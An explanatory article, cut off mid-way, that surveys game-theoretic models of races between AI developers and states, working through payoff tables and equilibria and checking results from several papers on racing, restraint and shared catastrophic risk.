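# Game-theoretic models of AI development races: when restraint is an equilibrium and when racing dominates

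## What a model of an AI race contains

In an AI development race, companies or states, called developers, each try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do, and moving faster raises the chance of a disaster. Economists and AI researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome also depends on what others decide. In the simplest models, the players are developers who can either race, developing as fast as possible, or show restraint and accept a slower pace for the sake of safety.

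In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from one obstacle to this, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Whether that expectation gives a firm good reason to race depends on assumptions that a model makes explicit.

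### The parts of a race

Most models have two equally able developers, mainly to keep the algebra short. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also assume a pure profit motive as a deliberate simplification, though they say they do not find it plausible. A company's other motives mostly push it towards caution, so a company that wants only profit is something like the worst case.

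A model must also specify what a developer can choose. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into rounds and gives each developer a choice between a safe and an unsafe action in every round. An unsafe developer saves the cost of precautions and moves faster by a factor *s*, so if a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and *s* is 1.5, the unsafe one needs about 67. Fudenberg and Koh instead let each developer choose any speed between zero and one and change it at any moment. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), allows only one decision, when to stop, and a developer that has stopped cannot start again.

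Payoffs come as a prize at the end, as income along the way, or as both. Han and colleagues include a benefit *b* in each round and a much larger prize *B* for the first to finish. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finishing prize. A firm with capability *A*ᵢ, facing a rival with capability *A*ⱼ, earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where α > β > 0. If, for example, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a firm that advances one unit alone raises its profit by 35%. If only the rival advances, the firm's profit falls by about 10%. If both advance one unit, each firm's profit rises by 22%. So the firms are rivals, but they also have a common interest in progress, as long as nothing goes wrong.

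What each developer knows matters as much as what it earns. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that firms always see each other's capabilities, then let a firm hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The order of moves also affects what a developer knows when it acts. Two developers who each decide once, at the same moment, cannot react to each other, but if the race has rounds, a developer can respond in round two to what it saw in round one.

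Finally, race models differ in how the race ends, if it ends at all. In Han and colleagues' model, it ends when someone has completed all the steps. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment in which language models play a similar game, keeps the number of rounds secret from the players. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only a disaster ends the profits. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may be a perpetual effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. They also question the first-mover advantage that nearly every race model assumes, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better.

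### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy specifies what a developer would do at every point the race might reach, given what it would know by then. The two developers are A and B.

A *dominant strategy* is best for a player whatever the others do. If A does better by racing than by restraining, whether B races or restrains, then racing is dominant for A.

Dominance has to hold over the whole race, not just within a single round. In the game that the language models played, the unsafe action dominates in every round because it gives a higher payoff than the safe one, whatever the other company does. But each unsafe choice also raises the chance of a setback after the last round, so unsafe play may still be the worse strategy for the race as a whole.

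A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If A and B would each lose by racing while the other restrains, then mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) traces the idea to a one-page article that John Nash published in 1950.

In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that players would never carry out. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium whose threats and promises would still be worth carrying out at every point the game could reach. Suppose A threatens to give its best model away for free if B trains a larger one. If giving the model away would ruin A, B has no reason to believe the threat, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium can depend on it.

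A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state of the race. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally describes a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. Under such a strategy, A may slow down because it is six months ahead of B, but it may not speed up merely because B broke a promise last year. This rules out most retaliation, so if restraint is a Markov perfect equilibrium, it can survive without punishment for past conduct. Restraint might still be possible when racing is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, if developers punish each other for past conduct.

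The *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one period later. If A's yearly discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, then $100 million due in a year counts as $90 million for A and $50 million for B. Continuous-time models use a discount rate *r* instead, and weight a payoff at time *t* by exp(−*rt*). A yearly factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 10.5% a year.

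The *hazard rate* is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If A and B race under a constant hazard of 2% a year, they have about an 82% chance of avoiding disaster for ten years. When the hazard λ changes over time, the probability of surviving to time *t* is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

A given risk of disaster matters less to an impatient developer, even one that fully believes in the risk. A developer that earns a steady profit of 1 a year, and loses everything in a disaster, values its future at 1/(*r* + λ), where *r* is its discount rate and λ is the hazard rate of disaster. With a discount rate of 10%, that value is 10 without any hazard and about 8.3 with a hazard of 2%, a loss of a sixth. With a discount rate of 50%, the same hazard reduces the value by only about 4%.

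### Why an equilibrium is not a prediction

Many games have several equilibria, often with "dramatically different properties" (Mailath 1998), so the theorist must also work out which one people will play. This problem is serious in AI races. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when the danger is neither very low nor very high, both firms race at full speed forever in one equilibrium. In another, firms that start level limit their capabilities to what safety research can support. The payoffs, hazard and information are the same in both equilibria, but each firm has different expectations about what the other will do.

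Leaders of AI companies have also expressed preferences that depend on what their competitors do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, both mutual restraint and mutual racing could be equilibria.

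"Cooperation is an equilibrium" means only that developers who expected restraint from each other would have no reason to abandon it themselves. It doesn't explain how they would come to expect restraint. To argue that cooperation will happen, a theorist has to show more, for instance that every equilibrium of the game involves restraint, and must still assume that the developers play an equilibrium.

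### From patent races to AI races

Economists developed much of this framework before AI was a concern, to study firms competing for a patent, where the first to make the discovery takes most or all of the reward. In one early model, from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success. No firm can pull ahead, so they all compete hard until one makes the discovery.

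*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets experience accumulate, which completely changes the result. In its first model, two firms compete for a patent that would repay the research of one firm but not of two. Each firm's hazard rate, its chance of making the discovery at any given moment, rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both kept going, the early firm would be the first to gain enough experience that staying in is profitable even against a competitor. It would then stay, and the late firm would quit to avoid a loss. The late firm foresees this and drops out at the start. A head start of any size is enough to produce this outcome, even though discovery is partly luck and the late firm might have won.

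The argument fails if the follower can jump ahead. That can happen if the research has several stages, or if the leader sees its rival's effort only after a delay and so cannot respond in time. As the delay shrinks to zero, the leader's monopoly returns. The argument also assumes that two firms cannot both make money. If they could, research would be a dominant strategy and neither would drop out.

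Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players racing to a finishing line for a prize they cannot divide. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is, how efficiently each makes progress and how far each has to go.

In models of patent races, the worst outcome for a loser is wasted spending. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, identifies this limit as the assumption that fails in an AI race. Quitting a patent race ends a firm's losses, but a developer that quits an AI race may still be harmed if the winner's system goes wrong. This changes what researchers study. Research on patent races mostly examined who wins and whether firms compete at all, while Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far the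 leading technology advances before the firms stop.

### Shared and private risk

Each modeller chooses whether a disaster harms only the developer who caused it (*private* risk) or all the developers (*shared* risk), and this choice greatly affects the model's conclusions. Sharing the risk does not always give every developer more reason for restraint, as a small example shows.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each gain 6 by racing, whatever the other does, and lose 100 in a disaster. If the risk is private, a developer that races has a 10% chance of a disaster that harms only itself. Its expected loss is 10, which is more than 6, so restraint is dominant. If the risk is shared and depends only on the most advanced system in existence, both developers face a 10% chance of disaster if either races and none if neither does. When B restrains, racing still gives A an expected loss of 10, so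 A restrains. When B races, A's restraint would not lower the risk, so A races for the gain of 6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria, which makes this an assurance game. Sharing the risk has made restraint more fragile, even though the gain from racing and the loss in a disaster are unchanged.

This result depends on the assumption about the most advanced system. If each racer instead added an independent 10% risk, two racers would face a 19% chance of disaster. A's decision to join B would then raise the risk by 9 percentage points, for an expected loss of 9, and restraint would be dominant again. A shared disaster deters a developer only to the extent that the developer's own choice changes its probability. Even then, A considers only its own loss and ignores the equal loss it imposes on B.

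Tan models an extreme version of the fragile case, a race already under way in which the rival accelerates by default. He argues that the cost of a shared catastrophe then appears identically in both players' payoffs and cancels out of the decision when to deploy, so even a very large catastrophe deters neither player. This result depends on the premise that waiting does not lower a developer's own exposure. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also has a shared disaster, one that ends both firms' profits, but perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high. In their model, the hazard depends on how far the more capable firm's capabilities have outpaced safety. A firm that is ahead can therefore reduce the danger by pausing, so the cost of disaster does not cancel out of its decision.

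Han and colleagues compared private and shared risk. In their main model, a setback affects only the unsafe developer, and a developer that is always unsafe suffers one with probability *p*. A supplement adds a parameter γ for how far the harm spreads, so a safe developer facing an always-unsafe rival keeps on average a share 1 − γ*p* of its payoff. With *p* = 0.6, the safe developer keeps its full payoff when risk is private (γ = 0) and an average of 40% when risk is fully shared (γ = 1).

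Sharing the risk made hardly any difference in short races, where the faster, unsafe rival takes the prize anyway and a disaster can destroy only what little the safe developer had. In long races it made unsafe play somewhat more common, because the safe developer also loses when its rival causes a disaster, which lowers the reward for being safe. The effect can be seen in a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy has the evolutionary edge over constant unsafe play if a newcomer using it is likelier to take over a population of unsafe developers than the reverse. In very long races without inspections, with Han and colleagues' values of *b* = 4 and a safety cost of 1, that requires *p* to exceed 0.25 under private risk and 0.5 under shared risk.

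Whether this is worse depends on whose payoffs are counted. In that model, "social welfare" means the developers' average payoff and excludes the wider public. For values of *p* between 0.25 and 0.5, that average is higher if all developers are unsafe than if all are safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also leaves out the public, counting only the future profits that firms lose in a disaster. "Shared" in these models therefore means shared among the players. Fudenberg and Koh remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses.

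### The question in exact form

A race is fully specified by its payoffs, its information and its time structure, which covers the order of moves, whether a developer can reverse its decisions, and how the race ends. If racing is strictly dominant in the race as a whole, no equilibrium contains restraint. Even if racing is not dominant, mutual restraint may not be an equilibrium, for example if each developer would restrain only against a rival that races. Analyzing a model therefore means finding separately which combinations of payoffs, information and time structure allow an equilibrium with mutual restraint and which make racing dominant.

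## Which payoffs make racing the dominant choice

The simplest race has two developers who each choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or show restraint. This game can take four forms, and racing is dominant in only one of them. An example with invented numbers shows how the four forms differ.

### Two developers and one decision

Each developer values winning safely at 1 and a safe win by its rival at *L*, which is between 0 and 1. A disaster leaves both with 0. If both restrain, each has an even chance of winning and no disaster can happen, so each has an expected payoff of (1 + *L*)/2. A developer that races alone is certain to win, but it causes a disaster with probability *p*₁. Its expected payoff is 1 − *p*₁, and its restrained rival's is (1 − *p*₁)*L*. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the probability of disaster is *p*₂, so each has an expected payoff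 of (1 − *p*₂)(1 + *L*)/2.

Suppose first that the rival restrains. Racing then yields 1 − *p*₁ and restraint yields (1 + *L*)/2, so racing pays only if

*p*₁ < (1 − *L*)/2.

Now suppose that the rival races. Joining in yields (1 − *p*₂)(1 + *L*)/2 and restraint yields (1 − *p*₁)*L*, so racing pays only if

*p*₂ < 1 − 2*L*(1 − *p*₁)/(1 + *L*).

Racing is dominant when both inequalities hold. With *L* = 0.5, the first requires *p*₁ to be below 0.25. The second requires *p*₂ to be below about 0.47 if *p*₁ is 0.2, and below about 0.53 if *p*₁ is 0.3. Four pairs of risks then give four different games:

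| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Both restrain | Lone racer | Its restrained rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.525 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Assurance game |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Restraint is dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races gets a payoff of 0.80 instead of 0.75 if its rival shows restraint, and 0.525 instead of 0.40 if its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 0.525 each, although mutual restraint would give them 0.75 each. A developer that abandons mutual restraint gains only 0.05 but lowers its rival's payoff by 0.35.

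In the assurance game, a lone racer gets 0.70, less than the 0.75 it would get under mutual restraint, so restraint is the best reply to restraint. But racing is still the best reply to racing, because a player facing a racer gets 0.45 by racing and only 0.35 by holding back.

In chicken, each developer wants to race only if the other yields, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. In two equilibria, exactly one developer races. In a third, each developer races with probability one third. A race between two developers is twice as dangerous as in the prisoner's dilemma, but disaster is less likely because that danger keeps at least one developer out of the race most of the time. The probability of disaster is 20% if one developer yields and about 16% if both choose at random, compared with 30% in the prisoner's dilemma, where both race.

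The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the first three games among the classic social dilemmas and calls the assurance game the stag hunt. The fourth game is not a dilemma, because restraint is best whatever the rival does.

The lower the value of losing, *L*, the more risk of disaster a developer will accept to race a restrained rival. If the loser gets nothing (*L* = 0), the developer will accept a risk of up to 50%, because racing turns an even chance of winning into a certain one, barring disaster. If losing safely is worth 0.8, the limit is 10%. At *L* = 1, losing safely is worth as much as winning, so the developer gains nothing by racing.

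If a single racer creates the full risk, as in the earlier example of shared risk, then *p*₂ = *p*₁ and the second inequality reduces to *L* < 1. Chicken and dominant restraint are then impossible, which leaves only the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

### How much trust restraint needs

In an assurance game, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to restrain. In the table, restraint yields 0.05 more than racing if the rival restrains and 0.10 less if the rival races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival restrains is above the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 0.10/0.15, or about 67%. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will restrain.

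Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and these correspond closely to the parts of the game. *High Trust* means that a developer is confident its rival will show restraint. *Shared Upside* means that mutual restraint has a high payoff, and *Shared Downside* means that mutual racing has a low one. *Low Exposure* means that a restrained developer loses little if its rival races, and *Low Advantage* means that a lone racer gains little.

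In a single simultaneous decision, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if its payoff is at least as high as the payoff from racing alone. Of these conditions, only Shared Upside and Low Advantage affect that comparison, and the other three help once it holds. For example, if the danger when both sides race rises from *p*₂ = 0.3 to 0.6 in the table's prisoner's dilemma, Shared Downside increases, but the game becomes chicken, in which mutual restraint is still not an equilibrium. If the risks instead stay the same and the payoff from losing safely rises from 0.5 to 0.7, mutual restraint yields 0.85 while racing alone still yields 0.80. The result is an assurance game, in which each side needs about 41% confidence that the other will show restraint.

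Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as one in which all companies would be better off cooperating, but each thinks it should defect given what it expects the others to do. They adapt an older definition by the social theorist Jon Elster, which requires defection to be better regardless of what the others do. Their version therefore covers both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which trust has failed.

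They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the game, this means that a company that cuts corners while its rivals do not gains too little to make it worthwhile.

### The size of the prize

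Most of the recent models concern states, usually the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, models two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*.

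Unlike in the constructed example, the faster country does not always win. A country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so acceleration is dominant if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

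If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With *A* = 1, *B* = 0.5 and *x* = 0, the threshold is *c* = 0.25, the same as the limit on *p*₁ in the constructed example. If the slower country still came first 40% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.05. A large prize therefore makes racing dominant only if cutting safety also greatly improves a country's chance of winning it.

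Despite the paper's title, the model does not determine which of the two games the United States and China are playing, because Abraham and colleagues put no numbers on *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*. They conclude that if both countries judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if both judge the reverse, cooperation can be stable. They also analyse a version with repeated decisions.

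The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so it does not affect the decision of a country whose rival is already accelerating, and acceleration is always the best reply to acceleration. This is the case *p*₂ = *p*₁ again, and it explains why chicken and dominant restraint hardly figure in the RAND report. Abraham and colleagues describe the conditions that would produce chicken in their model as generally unrealistic, but they acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the constructed example, raising *p*₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 turns an assurance game into one where restraint is dominant.

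They also assume that both countries see the risk in the same way. Restraint looks harder without this assumption, because in this model one country with a low estimate of the cost is enough to start a race. Suppose the dividing line is 0.25, and one country puts the cost at 0.3 while the other puts it at 0.2. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried country would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows its rival's estimate, it accelerates too.

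Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, finds a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China before adding any existential risk. In his one-shot game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. "Defection" here means hindering the rival rather than speeding up one's own work. Adding AGI-related "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Root finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

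The results in both RAND papers depend on the first developer to arrive gaining a large advantage over the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the strongest version of this premise, that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some point a single step up gives a developer power over everyone one step behind. But a developer at level 30 may be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, the winner would need a very long lead, not just first place, to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

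There is reason to doubt that anyone could keep such a lead. Followers can copy from the leader, for instance by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models. Well-resourced states can steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at levels 2 to 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means resisting the most determined state attackers. A state that feared permanent subjection might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

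A feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems could still open a large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a loop would also raise the risk that nobody controls the result, in which case no state would have the advantage. They do not regard any of this as conclusive, since AI might, for example, improve defence more than attack and make theft much harder. If they are right, *L* is higher in the constructed example, because losing the race no longer means losing everything. Raising *L* from 0 to 0.8 lowers the risk needed to deter a lone racer from 50% to 10%.

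### Disaster compared with defeat

A second way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to argue that disaster would be much worse than defeat, even though defeat would be terrible. In the constructed example with *L* = 0, a developer regards the two as equally bad. This may be reasonable for a company facing bankruptcy, but it seems odd for a state comparing human extinction with subordination to a rival.

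*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be worse than defeat by any amount. The preprint models when self-interest would lead states to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*; if there is one, both get −*C*. *W*, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1, and *C*, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, can exceed 1.

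The model's other two variables affect who wins. The capability gap Δ measures how far one state is ahead, and the uncertainty σ measures how loosely the result depends on the gap and on the states' choices. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, whereas pausing carries no such risk.

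Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%. Whether this is worth a 15% risk depends on *C*. If *s* is the racer's chance of avoiding disaster, here 0.85, pausing is the best reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

The right-hand side comes to about 1.6, and a similar calculation against a racing rival gives about 8.9. Racing is therefore dominant if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. A safe loss is worth 0 here and a safe win 1, so a *C* of 1.6 means that disaster is worse than a safe loss by 1.6 times the difference between a safe win and a safe loss.

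These limits change with the other variables. If *W* is 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ is 0.2, so that extra speed adds less to the chance of winning, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. Their formula does not quite support this, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1. One of them therefore always succeeds, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict.

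The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 people, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. At a risk of 5%, with *W* still 1 and σ still 0.1, racing would be dominant up to a *C* of about 2.9. Pausing would become dominant at a *C* of about 5.2, lower than before, because in this model a smaller cut in safety also gives a smaller gain in speed.

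Unequal states can have opposite dominant strategies. For example, one state may be far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice (Δ = 0.2 with σ = 0.1). If *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The follower does best to race whatever the leader does, since racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *Subversion*. Results from symmetric games, where restraint by one side tends to go with restraint by the other, may therefore not carry over to unequal states.

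Roussel and colleagues cite public warnings, polls and government action as evidence that perceptions of *C* are rising. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause attracted over 30,000 signatures. In one later poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In November 2023, twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. This is decent evidence that more people are worried, but it does not show whether a government's *C* is nearer to 1 or to 10, and the model's answer depends on that. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates geopolitics, and claim only that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people assume.

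### What mutual restraint leaves in place

In the constructed example and in the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, one developer still wins the race when both show restraint, but does so more safely. A state that regards defeat as ruin therefore faces a 50% chance of ruin even when both sides show restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a different kind of restraint, in which neither state builds superintelligence. They grant the premises of those who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue from these premises that the race is a *trust dilemma*, another name for an assurance game.

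The constructed example changes a lot if restraint means that neither developer builds the system. Suppose each developer then gets *M*. Racing against a restrained rival is better than restraint only if 1 − *p*₁ > *M*. A state that cares mainly about survival loses little by leaving superintelligence unbuilt, so *M* might be 0.95. Any risk above 5% would then deter it from racing alone, even if losing is worth nothing. If restraint still produced a winner and losing were worth nothing, the risk would have to exceed 50% to deter it.

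Katzke and Futerman also argue that if winning the race gives a decisive advantage, the prize is larger but disaster is more likely. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene before the leader had won. Only a very rapid jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control. Abraham and colleagues treat the size of the prize and the risk of disaster as independent, and list this as a limitation of their model.

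Loss of control is not the only danger. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was complete. Secrecy would not easily solve this problem, because a rival that can spy on the project can keep pace with it, and one that cannot may be more inclined to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Even a controlled superintelligence would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, so a democracy that won the race might destroy the democratic system it had raced to protect.

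Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a game in which each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits the argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a state should show restraint if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. This would support their claim that even far from perfect verification could allow cooperation.

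However, the 11% threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. They say that their analysis holds even if the preference for mutual restraint is mild. But if mutual restraint were worth 3, the game would be the standard stag hunt in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, and the required confidence would be 50%. Another of their examples requires even more confidence. A state on the verge of superintelligence sees a 10% chance of losing control of it if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that its rival will build superintelligence if it holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident of the rival's restraint. The two cases differ mainly in how a lone racer fares. In the matrix it gets a fifth of what mutual restraint would have given it, while in the example it has a 90% chance of avoiding harm. So the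 case for tolerating weak verification depends on racing being very dangerous even for a state that races alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with an assurance game, and they get there in steps that show which changes matter. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters.

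The paper first argues that a race would be far more dangerous than its advocates admit, and lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then doubts that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, and lowers the payoff for lone racing from 4 to 3. It says racing is now no longer dominant, but racing is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint if the rival restrains and better if the rival races. Finally, the paper raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would reduce the risks and bring benefits of its own. Only this last change makes restraint strictly better than racing when the rival restrains. Most of the paper's arguments about catastrophe support the first change, which makes mutual racing worse but leaves the incentive to race intact.

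They also argue that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that a race is unavoidable, and so bring about the race it feared. Their matrices cannot represent this effect because they describe a single simultaneous decision.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers mostly agree that racing is the best reply to a rival who is certain to race. This holds in the RAND model and in the trust dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues find the same for equal states unless *C* is very high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position because they think no rival is certain to race whatever happens. The main disagreement is over whether a developer does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint.

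On that comparison, opposite views about the size of the prize can lead to the same game. Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner's advantage is decisive and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, yet both arrive at an assurance game. Knowing whether the prize is decisive would therefore not settle whether racing is dominant, but it would help to determine what kind of agreement could hold without punishment. If the loser keeps most of what it values, an agreement to proceed more slowly may be enough, since at *L* = 0.8 a risk of just over 10% makes each developer prefer restraint to racing alone. If the loser keeps nothing, an agreement to slow down fails at any risk below 50%, because each side still expects the other to win half the time. Restraint would then hold only if the developers agreed not to build the system at all, or if both regarded the disaster as far worse than defeat.

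## How much safety developers give up to win

Developers can cut safety by degrees. A company might test a new system for two months, two weeks or two days, so a model can also represent how much safety the company gives up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) proposed a simple model of that choice, and several later models build on it. In the original model, each developer, or "team", chooses its level of safety once, at the same time as the others.

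### A race between teams of unequal ability

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no effect on the risk, because the losers never finish a system.

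The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of score. If µ is 0.1, that point is worth ten times the largest possible difference in capability, so skipping precautions decides the race. If µ is 10, most differences in capability are too large for a team to overcome by skipping precautions.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of losing, *L*, in the earlier examples equals 1 − *e*.

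Low enmity can come from a great fear of disaster as well as from goodwill. On this model's scale, a state that values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −*C* has an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*). If *C* is 9, its enmity is only 0.1, however much it dislikes its rival.

### When no team knows its own ability

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew their own resources and knowledge but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed.

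All the teams are then in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The higher chance of winning is therefore worth ε*se*/µ.

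The cut also has a cost. The team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 1/2. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, an even chance of winning multiplied by an even chance that the system works. If both chose total safety, each would get 0.5. But total safety is not an equilibrium, because a team that cut its safety by a small amount ε would gain about ε from a better chance of winning and lose only about ε/2 from the added risk of disaster.

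If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives *s* = 1 and the danger disappears. In general, it is an equilibrium for every team to choose total safety when µ is at least *en*, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 would need a µ of at least 5. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that if the winner has promised to give away much of its profit, the teams behave as if their enmity *e* were lower.

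### When teams know their own ability

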